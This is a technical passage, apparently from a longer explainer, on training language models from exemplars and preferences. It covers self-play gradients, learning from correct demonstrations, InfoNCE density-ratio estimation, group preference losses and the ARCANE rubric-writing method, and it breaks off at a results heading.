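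Σ π(y) ∇ ln π(y) = Σ ∇ π(y) = ∇ 1 = 0

because probabilities always sum to one. Pushing down on the model's own outputs therefore adds noise but no direction. This holds for any model class, provided the loss is linear and the outputs come from the current model. Any gain from self-play has to come from breaking one of those conditions or from the effects of finite training.

### Why reinforcement learning still does better

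Swamy and colleagues then tested the equivalence for comparisons and found that it fails in practice. They trained Pythia language models to write summaries, using the same data, starting checkpoint and optimiser for both procedures. In the two-stage procedure, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst as a new comparison. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage procedure beat DPO on the original comparisons by 10 to 12 percentage points across a range of dataset sizes.

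They considered several explanations and favour the idea that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Fitting a reward model first tends to find a simple reward, so the search then covers only the policies that are best for some simple reward. They prove that, under conditions like those above, this produces the maximum-likelihood policy within that smaller set. If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. It shrank to about one point for two-word summaries and vanished when the reward was overlap with a human-written reference summary, which a judge can compute only by knowing the reference. Both results support the explanation, though they come from a single kind of task.

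The claim in the paper's title holds only under its assumptions. Modelling what makes an output good before modelling how to write one worked better in the paper's experiments.

### When the acceptable outputs are simpler than the expert's habits

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns that preference into a formal assumption. In its basic setting, each prompt has a possibly huge set of correct answers, and the learner sees one of them per training prompt. The learner succeeds if its answers to new prompts are correct nearly as often as the demonstrator's. Foster and colleagues assume that the demonstrator belongs to a small class of policies Π, whereas Joshi and colleagues assume only that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a small class of reward functions 𝓡. The demonstrator can choose among correct answers in any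 way.

One reward function can fit many different analysts. Suppose the firm would accept A, B or C in each of twenty quarters. An analyst who follows that reward function might have any of seven possible sets of favourites each quarter, so even if she picks evenly among her favourites, there are 7^20, or about 8 × 10^16, possible analysts.

When every demonstration is correct, the assumption about rewards is also weaker than the one about demonstrators. Any class of demonstrators can be converted into a class of reward functions that is no larger, by counting as correct every output a demonstrator might produce. This conversion is uninformative for softmax models, because they give every output some probability and so every output would count as correct.

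Joshi and colleagues prove that likelihood can fail in this setting in two ways. Suppose one candidate rule accepts only A and another accepts both A and D. If the firm follows the stricter rule, every exemplar is an A. A policy fitted by maximising likelihood over all policies that obey either rule must then produce A for the quarters in the folder. But it may produce D for every new quarter, since that doesn't lower the likelihood of the exemplars. More exemplars don't help if most prompts remain new. The theorem shows only that some maximum-likelihood policy fails, though. Others would answer A, and a trained network would probably be one of these because it tends to treat similar prompts alike.

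The trainer could avoid such ties by allowing only one policy per rule, the one that picks evenly among all the answers the rule accepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that this can fail too. For example, there might be twenty possible answers and two rules, a true one that accepts eleven and a false one that accepts ten, with one answer in common. If the demonstrator always gives the common answer, each exemplar has probability 1/10 under the false rule and 1/11 under the true one. Maximizing likelihood therefore selects the false rule however many exemplars there are, and the fitted policy is correct one time in ten. This happens because the policy class doesn't include a policy that favours one accepted answer over the others, as the demonstrator does.

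Their own algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate reward function, starting at 1. For each prompt, it gives the answer accepted by the reward functions with the most total weight, then uses the exemplar to update the weights. If a reward function rejects the exemplar, its weight drops to zero. If it accepts the exemplar but rejects the algorithm's answer, its weight doubles. If it accepts both, its weight stays the same.

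Suppose the trainer considers the same four rules for the firm every quarter. Reply D starts with the largest weight, 3, so the algorithm answers D. This is wrong because the exemplar is an A.

| Replies the rule accepts | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C (the true rule) | 1 | 2 |
| A and D | 1 | 1 |
| B and D | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | 1 | 0 |

Reply A now has a weight of 3, B and C each have 2, and D has 1, so the algorithm outputs A from then on, even though no feedback marked D as wrong.

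The total weight never rises. The algorithm's answer had at least as much weight behind it as the exemplar, so doubling some rules' weights adds no more than setting others to zero removes. The true rule's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the algorithm makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the starting total |𝓡|, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|𝓡| mistakes. In the example the limit is two, and the algorithm made one. A majority vote among the surviving rules, with no doubling, can make a number of mistakes proportional to |𝓡|.

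To answer new prompts after m exemplars, the algorithm picks one of its m stages at random and uses the weights from that stage. If all the exemplars are correct, then with probability at least 1 − δ it falls short of a perfect score by at most

( 16 log|𝓡| + 12 log(2/δ) ) / m

The bound does not depend on the number of possible texts or the number of correct ones. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the bound gains a term that shrinks like 1/√m. As with likelihood, five exemplars are too few, because with four candidate rules, 95% confidence and natural logarithms, the bound first falls below 1 at 67 exemplars.

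This is hard to use on a language model for two reasons. A direct implementation needs time and memory proportional to |𝓡|, which is exponential in the number of parameters of a reward model. The trainer also has to choose a class that contains the true rule, and Joshi and colleagues leave open which class to choose. Pretraining provides a policy that already writes fluent reports, but it doesn't provide a comparable set of reward functions.

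The better assumption depends on the stakeholder. If the analyst fills in a house template, her habits may be easier to describe than the partners' reasons for liking the result, so likelihood is the natural choice. If she writes freely and the partners check a few things, the reward is simpler to describe than her habits.

### Reproducing the exemplars or matching their quality

Foster and colleagues measure success by reward and treat copying the expert's distribution as a means to it. Joshi and colleagues also measure success by reward, but argue that copying the distribution is unnecessary and sometimes impossible. For example, if every answer to every prompt were correct, a learner could earn full reward without seeing any exemplars, but no number of exemplars would let it copy one demonstrator's habits on prompts it had never seen.

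They argue that people usually want a language model to earn high reward. In a mathematics competition, for example, any complete proof earns full marks, whatever its style. They also argue that when people disagree about the answer, the model should give a fuller response that reflects the uncertainty instead of imitating the spread of opinion.

This argument is convincing for proofs but less so for the firm. If A, B and C are equally good, a model that always writes A gets full reward, although its forward KL from the ideal policy is infinite. A reward for single outputs can favor a table when the quarter's figures call for one, but it cannot favor including a table one time in five, because every mixture of A, B and C gets the same reward.

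The trainer can't tell from the folder whether the firm values the mixture of report types, because a firm that doesn't care would also have five reports of mixed types. The trainer has to ask the partners whether they would mind if every report from now on opened with the conclusion.

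## Comparing an exemplar with a group of alternatives

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the exemplars, but a trainer can also sample any number of other outputs from the model for the same prompt. Comparing these with the exemplars shows where the model and the ideal policy differ. The group-wise contrast makes this comparison a classification task, in which a scoring function learns to pick out one exemplar mixed with several alternatives. The best scoring function gives the density ratio between the ideal policy and the source of the alternatives, up to a constant, without requiring any probabilities under the ideal policy.

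### The loss and its best score

Take K candidates for one prompt. The first, y₁, is an exemplar, so it is a sample from the ideal policy p. The other K − 1 are negatives, which the trainer samples from a known distribution q. A scoring function s gives each candidate a number, and a softmax turns the K numbers into probabilities. The loss is

L = average of −ln [ exp s(y₁) / ( exp s(y₁) + … + exp s(y_K) ) ]

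To find the best score, suppose someone shuffles the group and hides which candidate is the exemplar. If it is candidate i, the probability of drawing this group is p(yᵢ) times the product of q(yⱼ) over all the other candidates. This equals p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) times the product of q over the whole group, and that product is the same whichever candidate is the exemplar. Writing w(y) for the density ratio p(y)/q(y), Bayes' rule gives

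P( candidate i is the exemplar ) = w(yᵢ) / ( w(y₁) + … + w(y_K) )

The loss is the average cross-entropy between these probabilities and the softmax, and a cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions agree. The best softmax therefore matches these probabilities in every group that can occur. For any two outputs in a group, exp( s(y) − s(y′) ) must then equal w(y)/w(y′), so s and ln w can differ only by a constant:

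s(y) = ln [ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ] + c(x)

The constant c(x) can differ between prompts because each group has only one prompt, and adding the same number to every score in a group leaves the softmax unchanged. The result does not depend on K, so even one negative per exemplar leads to the same best score.

The derivation assumes unlimited exemplars and a scoring function that can take any values. It also requires q to give some probability to everything the stakeholder wants, which every softmax model does. An output that neither source produces gets no training signal. For example, if the source of the negatives never produced boilerplate, reply D would never appear in a group and its score could be anything.

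With only five exemplars, the trainer has to restrict the class of scoring functions, as in Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan's method. Otherwise the loss can fall towards zero simply because those five texts get ever higher scores.

The method grew out of noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed in 2010 for models whose probabilities take too much computation to normalise. Their classifier labels one sample at a time as data or noise. Ma and Collins (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models*, trace its spread into language modelling, where in 2012 Mnih and Teh used the one-at-a-time version to predict the next word, and in 2016 Jozefowicz and colleagues introduced the softmax version. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, gave the softmax loss its usual name,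 InfoNCE, and derived its best score much as above. They used it to learn features of speech, images and text, with the true continuation of a recording as the positive example and random samples as negatives. ARCANE has a listwise corollary that also compares several outputs at once.

### What the score ranks

In the four-reply example, suppose the untrained model supplies the negatives and c(x) is zero.

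| Reply | Ideal policy | Model | Ratio | Score | Model × ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 1.10 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −∞ | 0 |

The score ranks B and C above A, although the firm wants A most often. For example, a group of one A and one B can arise with A as the exemplar (probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05) or with B as the exemplar (probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15). Guessing that B is the exemplar is right three times in four, because the model often writes A and rarely writes B.

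The score corrects the distribution of the negatives, so it has to be combined with that distribution. Multiplying the model's probabilities by the ratios gives exactly the ideal policy, as the last column shows. A trainer who treated the score as a measure of quality and always sent the highest-scoring reply would send only B. The ranking also depends on the negatives. If they came from a source that wrote all four replies equally often, the ratios would be 2, 1.2, 0.8 and 0, and A would rank first.

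This also means a good negative does no harm. Half the negatives here are type A, which the firm would happily send. Type A appears just as often among the exemplars, so its effects in the two groups cancel and its ratio is 1.

If c(x) is not zero, the products don't sum to one, and the trainer has to divide by their total. That total is e^c(x), which equals the average of exp s(y) over samples from q, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling. The estimate is poor when the ratio is very large on outputs that q rarely produces, because the sample will usually miss them. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, instead remove the constant during training. They add some groups that contain no exemplar and an extra answer, "none of these", with a fixed weight. This sets the scale of the scores, so the best score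 is exactly ln w. This change made their estimates of mutual information much more accurate but did not improve the features the network learned.

### Using the policy as the scoring function

The trainer could train a separate network to produce the scores, but a language model can supply them itself. If the negatives come from the reference policy π_ref, the score is

s(y) = β ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

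where β is a positive number that the trainer chooses. Training the score now trains the policy π. Setting this expression equal to the best score gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × [ p(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]^(1/β)

With β = 1, the reference policy cancels and π equals the ideal policy. The constant c(x) is then zero, because π and p must both sum to one. With any other β, the correction is too strong or too weak.

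| β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |

At β = 0.1, the fully trained model almost never writes A, and its forward KL from the ideal policy is 4.49 nats, up from 0.468 before training. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference for the same difference in score, and here it moves far past the target.

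At β = 1, the contrast and supervised fine-tuning have the same optimum, and their expected first steps point in the same direction. Before the first update, π equals π_ref, so all the scores are zero and the softmax gives each candidate a probability of 1/K. The negatives' contribution to the gradient averages to zero, as in the linear version of SPIN, so the expected gradient is the likelihood gradient multiplied by β(K − 1)/K. With four candidates and β = 1, the expected first step is three quarters the size of an ordinary fine-tuning step.

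The two methods differ later in training. In the contrastive gradient, the upward push on the exemplar is proportional to one minus its softmax probability, so an exemplar that already stands out from its group gets almost no further push. Fine-tuning, by contrast, keeps raising the exemplar's probability. The contrastive gradient also pushes each negative down in proportion to that negative's softmax probability, so the highest-scoring negatives get the strongest downward push.

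Noise-contrastive estimation was useful because it avoided normalising a model's probabilities, but a language model already normalises its own, token by token. Ma and Collins also show that the softmax version is at best as accurate as maximum likelihood when exemplars are plentiful and the model class contains the true distribution. The gap shrinks as the number of negatives grows, and is at most a constant divided by the square root of that number. Any advantage at β = 1 must therefore come from having few exemplars, a model class that excludes the true distribution, or the path that training takes. Keeping the score in a separate network has another possible advantage, the one Swamy and colleagues favour, which is that judging an output may be simpler than writing one.

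### An exemplar written independently or chosen from the group

The same loss also fits a different kind of data. Suppose nobody at the firm writes anything. A partner reads K drafts by the model and picks the best. A standard model of choice gives each draft a utility u(y) and assumes that the partner picks draft i with probability

exp u(yᵢ) / ( exp u(y₁) + … + exp u(y_K) )

The loss has the same formula as before, but it is now lowest when s(y) = u(y) + c(x). Differences in score therefore equal differences in utility, whatever distribution the drafts came from. With K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption behind pairwise comparisons, and using the policy-to-reference score gives the DPO loss.

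*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) expresses the best policy without utilities. For any two outputs, the ratio of their probabilities under the best policy equals their ratio under the reference policy multiplied by the odds that people prefer the first, with those odds raised to the power 1/β. If partners preferred B to A by three to one, then at β = 1 the ratio of B to A would be (0.1/0.5) × 3 = 0.6. The ideal policy has the same ratio, 0.3 to 0.5, so the same numbers can describe either kind of data.

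They have different meanings, though. Suppose the partners consider A, B and C equally good and never pick D unless they have to. Their choices give A, B and C equal scores, so the trained policy keeps the reference policy's split among them of 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14. The firm still wants a mixture of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but choices from a group cannot reveal that. Exemplars that the analyst wrote independently do reveal it as their number grows, and they produce ratios of 1, 3 and 2. A trainer who read those ratios as choices would wrongly conclude that the partners prefer B to A by three to one.

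The role of β differs too. With choices, π is proportional to π_ref × exp(u/β), which maximises expected utility minus β times KL(π ‖ π_ref). The trainer can set β to control how far the policy moves from the reference in favour of utility, and no value is uniquely correct. With independent exemplars, only β = 1 recovers the ideal policy.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He et al., 2024) connects the two readings by assuming that the ideal policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/α), where r is a reward and α is a constant. As in the exemplar case, one output in the group comes from the ideal policy and the rest come from the reference. Under this assumption, the logarithm of the density ratio is r/α plus a constant, so the score also measures reward. This works if the stakeholder's outputs follow the model's own distribution,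 reweighted by quality. But an analyst who wrote her reports before the model existed may differ from it for reasons unrelated to quality. For example, she may open with the risk three times as often as the model does simply because she was taught to write that way.

The folder of five reports fits the independent case. If the firm later adds drafts that partners picked from the model's output, the trainer should keep the rejected drafts with them and treat each group as one choice, because a picked draft on its own isn't a sample from either the ideal policy or the model.

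### The ceiling of ln K

The loss also gives an estimate of how far apart the two distributions are. Van den Oord and colleagues show that ln K − L is a lower bound on mutual information, and the same reasoning makes it a lower bound on KL(p ‖ q) here. When the model supplies the negatives, KL(p ‖ q) is the model's forward KL from the ideal policy. The original derivation uses an approximation, but *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) gives a proof.

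The bound ln K − L can never exceed ln K, because the softmax never gives the exemplar a probability above one and so L is never negative. Certifying a gap of 20 nats would therefore take groups of at least e^20 (about 485 million) candidates. Candidates are easier to obtain than exemplars because the model writes them, but generating 485 million reports to measure one gap would be impractical.

The estimate is too low even when the true divergence is well below the ceiling. In the four-reply example with K = 2, the best possible score gives a loss of 0.450 nats, so the estimate, ln 2 − L, is 0.244, about half of the true 0.468. With K = 100 it is about 0.464. Ryu and colleagues point out that the estimate is below the KL divergence at every finite K, which is true unless the two distributions are identical. They also state a tighter upper limit on the estimate, which in nats is KL − ln(1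 + (e^KL − 1)/K), but this limit cannot hold in general. For the four replies with K = 2 it is 0.207, less than the estimate of 0.244.

The ceiling of ln K limits the divergence that the loss can measure, but a trainer can still learn the best score with small groups because, as *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* notes, that score does not depend on group size. The trainer needs large groups only to estimate the divergence from the loss, and can avoid them entirely by using the policy as the scoring function. At β = 1, the average score of held-out exemplars then estimates McAllester and Stratos's lower bound on the reference policy's forward KL, with the trained policy as the rival model, and the ceiling of ln K does not apply to that bound.

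### Why easy negatives teach little

In a group of two, a negative that scores 10 below the exemplar has a softmax probability of about 1 in 22,000, and the gradient shrinks in proportion. The loss is then 0.00005 nats. If the true difference in log-ratio is 30, correcting the learned difference from 10 to 30 can lower the loss by at most that amount. A few thousand samples cannot reliably show such a small improvement, so the learned score can identify the exemplar almost perfectly and still be far from the true ratio.

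Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. They found that classifiers usually estimate ratios well when the KL divergence is below about 20 nats and often very badly when it is larger. Their simplest demonstration uses two bell curves centred on the same point, one a million times narrower than the other, and a classifier with a single parameter. The classifier could represent the true ratio, and a grid search found the lowest loss, so only the limited sample could cause an error. With 10,000 samples the estimate was far off, and the error fell only linearly as the sample grew exponentially. The KL divergence there is only about 13.3 nats, so estimates can be poor even below 20 nats.

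*Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates the cause with a similar pair of distributions in ten dimensions. As the two distributions move apart, the loss becomes flatter around its optimum, so a wide range of wrong scores gives a loss almost as low as the right one.

Even a short text can reach this range. If the ideal policy and the model differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, the gap reaches 20 nats after 200 tokens, which is less than a page of a client report.

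The choice of negatives also determines what the model can learn. Van den Oord and colleagues tested this on recordings of 251 speakers, using the learned features to classify speech sounds. Accuracy was 64.6% when the negatives came from other recordings by the same speaker, and 57.3% when they came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers. This is probably because the network could often reject a different speaker by voice alone, without using the speech sounds. Similarly, if the firm's negatives were its own reports on other quarters, the scoring function could succeed by matching figures to dates, and it would learn nothing about house style because every candidate would have it.

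Rhodes and colleagues address this by building a chain of intermediate distributions between p and q, estimating the ratio between each neighbouring pair, and multiplying the results. Each step is then a hard classification problem. For discrete data, they create the intermediate samples by joining part of one sample to part of another. With the chain, they estimated mutual information of more than 30 nats. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) extends this work with a classifier that handles more than two distributions at once. The idea is less promising for reports, because if the first half of an analyst's report were followed by the second half of a model's, the join would usually be easy to spot.

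A trainer can instead look for harder negatives. Self-play methods draw them from the model as it improves. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) samples the rejected outputs that are hardest for the current policy to distinguish from preferred ones, and reports better results than existing methods on alignment benchmarks. However, selecting negatives changes q, the distribution they follow. The best score is the log-ratio to q, so a trainer who selects hard negatives but still divides by π_ref will no longer recover the ideal policy at β = 1.

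### Softmax or one output at a time

Gutmann and Hyvärinen's original binary classifier can also be used with exemplars. It takes a single output and estimates the probability that the output is an exemplar. With K − 1 negatives for every exemplar, that probability is w(y) / ( w(y) + K − 1 ), and the best score is ln w(y) with no free constant. The binary classifier therefore learns the ratio w(y) itself, while the softmax learns only how ratios compare within a prompt.

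Ma and Collins show that this extra demand can lead to the wrong answer. Their counterexample has two prompts with two possible outputs each. The true probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4 for the first prompt, and 1/2 and 1/2 for the second. The model has one parameter for the first of these four numbers and a single shared parameter for the other three. It can still represent the true probabilities, because its scores only need to be correct relative to one another within each prompt, and the softmax version recovers them. The binary version fits absolute values, so it fits 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2 with their average, 7/12. For the first prompt, it then estimates odds of 3 to 7 instead of 1 to 3, however much data it has.

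The binary version is guaranteed to work if the model's scores already correspond to normalised probabilities, apart from one constant shared by all prompts. Mnih and Teh had set every prompt's constant to zero because it worked well in practice. A language model used as its own scoring function meets the condition at β = 1, since its probabilities sum to one for every prompt, so the counterexample does not apply. At other values of β, the binary version can still fail. With β = 0.1 in the four-reply example, the binary optimum would require the policy to give B a probability of about 5,905. The softmax absorbs the excess into c(x), but the binary loss cannot, so no policy reaches its optimum.

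Ma and Collins also compared the two on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, using small recurrent networks that were already behind the best models of 2018. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, where lower is better. On the largest network, with 1,600 negatives, the binary version scored 75.9 and the softmax 77.5, compared with 78.4 for maximum likelihood. Adding a penalty that pushed the normalising constants towards one improved the softmax to 75.0 and the binary version to 75.7. They conclude that the softmax is better with this penalty, which held for the medium and large networks but not for the small one, where the binary version scored 104.8 and the softmax 105.4.

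Preference training exposed another weakness of the softmax. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it can fall even when the good output becomes less likely. Suppose a group contains B as the exemplar and D as the negative, and β = 1. If training lowers B's probability from 0.1 to 0.037 and D's from 0.3 to 0.015, B's score drops by 1 and D's by 3. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.127 nats, although the model now writes B about a third as often. The probability that B and D lose goes to A and C here, but in a language model it can go to texts that appear in no group.

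This can happen when the groups contain only a tiny fraction of the possible outputs, as they always do for text, but not at the full optimum with β = 1, where the policy equals p and B has a probability of 0.3.

Chen and colleagues observed this decline in 2024 with DPO and with their own softmax loss, and proposed a binary loss to stop it. They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on outputs with numerical ratings. On MT-bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of ten, the model scored 7.63 with the softmax loss, 7.52 with the binary loss and 7.34 with DPO. When only pairwise comparisons were available, the binary loss kept the likelihood of preferred outputs from falling and did better than DPO in mathematics and coding. The experiments support the idea that absolute scores matter, but they don't show that the trainer has to stop using the softmax.

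*GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) later found a simpler remedy, which is to add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred outputs. It compared four group losses, including the softmax, on open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without this likelihood term, the score of the preferred outputs dropped substantially under all four losses, and adding the term largely prevented the drop. In training on mathematics problems with freshly sampled outputs, the term raised the softmax version's average score from 44.1 to 47.3, and some runs without it collapsed after early gains.

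When the trainer has exemplars, the added term is supervised fine-tuning on them. At β = 1, adding it doesn't change the optimum, since both losses are lowest at the ideal policy. At other values, the two losses are lowest at different policies, so the result depends on their weights. The evidence from *GroupDPO* is also indirect, because its preferred outputs were model outputs that a reward model or an answer checker had accepted, and its scores were per-token averages.

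Leng and colleagues also tested how many outputs a group needs. For a model with 7 billion parameters, results improved as groups grew from two outputs to eight, then levelled off. For the two larger models, every group loss scored one to three and a half points higher than DPO on single pairs. For the smallest model, DPO averaged 32.8, the same as the softmax and above the other three group losses, so the averages for that model don't support the paper's conclusion that groups consistently beat single pairs.

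Larger groups used to need much more memory because a straightforward implementation stores the intermediate results for every output at once. Leng and colleagues first compute each output's weight in the gradient, then process the outputs separately with those weights fixed. The gradient is the same, and memory use hardly grows with the size of the group.

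## ARCANE: a stakeholder's preferences written as a rubric

The contrastive losses above produce scores that nobody can interpret. A rubric also scores outputs, but it consists of written criteria with weights, so a partner at the firm could check it and change any line they disagree with. *ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) trains a language model to question a stakeholder and then write such a rubric. The training also uses the stakeholder's true score for every output, which is far more information than a folder of exemplars provides.

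### A manager, its workers and a hidden utility

The stakeholder in ARCANE has a utility U*(y|x), a number for how well output y satisfies them on task x. A small language model, the manager, can't see this utility but can ask the stakeholder questions before any work starts. It then writes a rubric with criteria cⱼ and weights wⱼ that sum to one. The workers are larger models that the manager cannot retrain, so they receive the rubric in their prompts. A verifier νⱼ, which is either a piece of code or a language model, marks each criterion between 0 and 1. The rubric's score for an output is

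û(y|x) = Σⱼ wⱼ νⱼ(cⱼ, x, y)

Masters and colleagues give an example rubric for a healthcare financial report, with 100 points in three stages.

| Stage | Criteria and points |
|---|---|
| Gate | Valid Word file, 10; required sections, 10; chart or table, 5 |
| Verification | Revenue totals match the source, 20; figures agree with each other, 15; top three revenue and expense categories correct, 15 |
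| Quality | Professional tone, 10; usable recommendations, 10; polished formatting, 5 |

Under this rubric, a report that has the wrong revenue totals but meets every other criterion scores 0.80, higher than the 0.75 for a report that has all its figures right but fails the three quality criteria.

The distance between the rubric and the stakeholder is the utility gap:

L_U = E[ ( U*(y|x) − û(y|x) )² ]

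In practice, Masters and colleagues count a system as aligned if û and U* rank the outputs in the same order, even if the gap between them isn't small, on the grounds that the same policy is then best under both. That is true if the workers can always produce the best output, but otherwise the sizes of the differences matter too. Suppose replies A, B and D are worth 1, 0.6 and 0, and the workers can either always write B or write A and D equally often. Always writing B is better, because it averages 0.6 and the mix averages 0.5. A rubric that scores the three replies 1, 0.4 and 0 ranks them correctly but favours the mix, because always writing B then averages only 0.4 and the mix still averages 0.5.

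### The two training stages

Human experts wrote a "gold" rubric for each of 219 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work such as preparing spreadsheets and reports. Masters and colleagues trained on 175 of the tasks and kept 44 for evaluation.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. A large language model writes conversations between manager and stakeholder that lead to the gold rubric, and the manager learns to reproduce the conversations and the rubric by maximizing their likelihood. The exemplars at this stage are therefore rubrics instead of reports.

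The second stage uses Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a variant of the GRPO method introduced earlier. For each task, the manager writes four rubrics, and a worker produces one output under each. Each rubric's return is the true utility of its output, U*(yₖ|x), minus some penalties. GSPO computes advantages from these returns as GRPO does.

GSPO differs from GRPO in how it limits each update. GRPO looks at how far the probability of each token has moved since sampling, while GSPO uses one average for the whole rubric Rₖ, which has |Rₖ| tokens:

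sₖ = [ π(Rₖ|x) / π_old(Rₖ|x) ]^(1/|Rₖ|)

The objective gives no incentive to raise sₖ above 1.2 for a good rubric or to lower it below 0.8 for a bad one. The upper limit is a weak restraint, because a rubric has roughly 200 tokens (about twelve criteria of 17 or 18 tokens each) and its probability would have to rise by a factor of about 7 × 10^15 to reach the limit. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 also keeps the manager close to its reference policy.

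One cost covers the money and time spent on verification. The other covers the stakeholder's effort:

C = ln( 1 + 0.1 n_easy + 0.5 n_medium + n_hard ) / ln 16

Here the n's count the easy, medium and hard questions. The penalty is 0.25 for one hard question and 1 for fifteen, before multiplication by a coefficient of 0.05. In the printed algorithm, however, all four rubrics follow the same conversation, so their question penalties are identical and cancel when the algorithm subtracts the mean. The manager therefore has no incentive to ask fewer questions. Masters and colleagues report steady trade-offs when they varied both penalty coefficients, so their code may differ from the printed algorithm.

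### The calibration theorem

A stakeholder might reveal a utility through scores, comparisons or picks from a group. Masters and colleagues prove a theorem about a scorer g trained on any of these. The target is what a perfect predictor would output, such as an output's average score or the probability that the stakeholder picks it. A fixed function, called a link, turns the scorer's number into a prediction of the target. The theorem makes three assumptions:

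- Coverage: training and later use draw candidates from the same sampler.
- Realizability: some setting of the scorer's parameters predicts the target exactly wherever the sampler can lead.
- Strict properness: for every case, the expected loss is lowest at the target and nowhere else.

Under these assumptions, any scorer that minimises the expected loss predicts the target exactly on all outputs the sampler can produce, except for a set with probability zero. If the target rises with utility, the scorer ranks those outputs in the same order as U*.

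Strict properness means that, in each case, only the target minimises the expected loss. By realizability, some scorer matches the target in every case. A scorer that missed the target with positive probability would have a higher average loss than this one, so it could not be a minimiser.

Squared error, for example, is strictly proper for an average score. If a partner marks the same report 10, 10 and 1 on different days, the prediction with the lowest squared error is 7, the mean. The prediction with the lowest absolute error is 10, so absolute error is not proper for the average.

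A corollary covers picks from a group C. It uses the model of choice described earlier, with the probability of picking y, q*(y|C), proportional to exp(βU*(y)). The scorer's predicted probability, q(y|C), is a softmax of g/τ, where τ is a constant. The average log loss is then

E[L] = E[ H(q*) + KL(q* ‖ q) ]

Suppose a partner would pick A, B and D with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the scorer predicts 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss is 0.986 nats, made up of 0.898 of entropy and 0.088 of KL divergence. Training can remove only the second part. Once it has,

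g(y) − g(y′) = τβ [ U*(y) − U*(y′) ]

for any two outputs in the group. The scores then equal the utilities up to a scale and a shift. In the example, they show that the difference in utility between B and D is about 1.6 times that between A and B. They don't show whether any of the three is good enough to send.

The unknown entropy matters less here than it did for the ideal policy. With four candidates it is at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so the loss determines the KL divergence to within that amount. But this divergence only compares the partner's picks with the scorer's predictions of them. It does not measure how often the model produces each output, so it can be zero even if the model writes boilerplate most of the time.

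Masters and colleagues label the corollary "InfoNCE", but of the two readings of that loss given earlier, it covers only the one in which the stakeholder chooses from the group. The firm's folder fits the other reading, so the corollary does not apply to it.

As with the contrastive losses, nothing constrains the scores of outputs outside the sampled support. Coverage is also hard to maintain, because better rubrics change what the workers write, and a scorer fitted to the earlier outputs may misjudge the new ones.

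Masters and colleagues cite work showing that real preferences systematically violate two assumptions behind pairwise preference models. The first is transitivity, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The second is that adding a third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. These findings are in some tension with using a utility function, which requires the first assumption, and with the softmax in the corollary, which requires the second.

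### How well the theorem fits the system

The theorem is about a scorer, but ARCANE trains a manager, and Masters and colleagues note that the two are separate. The reinforcement stage never compares û with U*. A rubric gets a high return if a worker reads it and writes something good, even if the same rubric would rank other outputs badly. For example, an instruction to recheck the revenue totals might help the worker, but a verifier that cannot tell whether the worker rechecked them gives every output the same mark.

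A firm with five reports also doesn't have the returns. One pass through the training tasks needs true utilities for 700 new outputs, and Masters and colleagues made two passes. They argue that relying on gold rubrics doesn't limit the method, because the theorem makes every form of supervision equivalent, but that equivalence holds for an ideal scorer. A manager trained on the partners' picks would need a second model to turn the picks into returns, and that model's errors would affect the training.

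In the experiments, a simulated stakeholder rather than a person scores each output, using the gold rubric. U* is therefore a weighted sum of about a dozen criteria, the same form as the rubrics the manager writes. This means the experiments can test whether a manager learns to recover a hidden rubric, but not whether a rubric captures what a stakeholder wants.

Evidence from law suggests that a gold rubric may not match a stakeholder's true utility. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys judged model answers to 30 legal tasks, with the answers written at three intended levels of quality. Their pairwise judgments recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, while their rubric scores reached only 0.150. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. First, prompting created the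 levels and changed every aspect of quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to capture those differences. Second, nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. The size of the gap may therefore not carry over to real work, but a gold rubric still needs checking before it is treated as a stakeholder's true utility.

### Results on the 44 tasks

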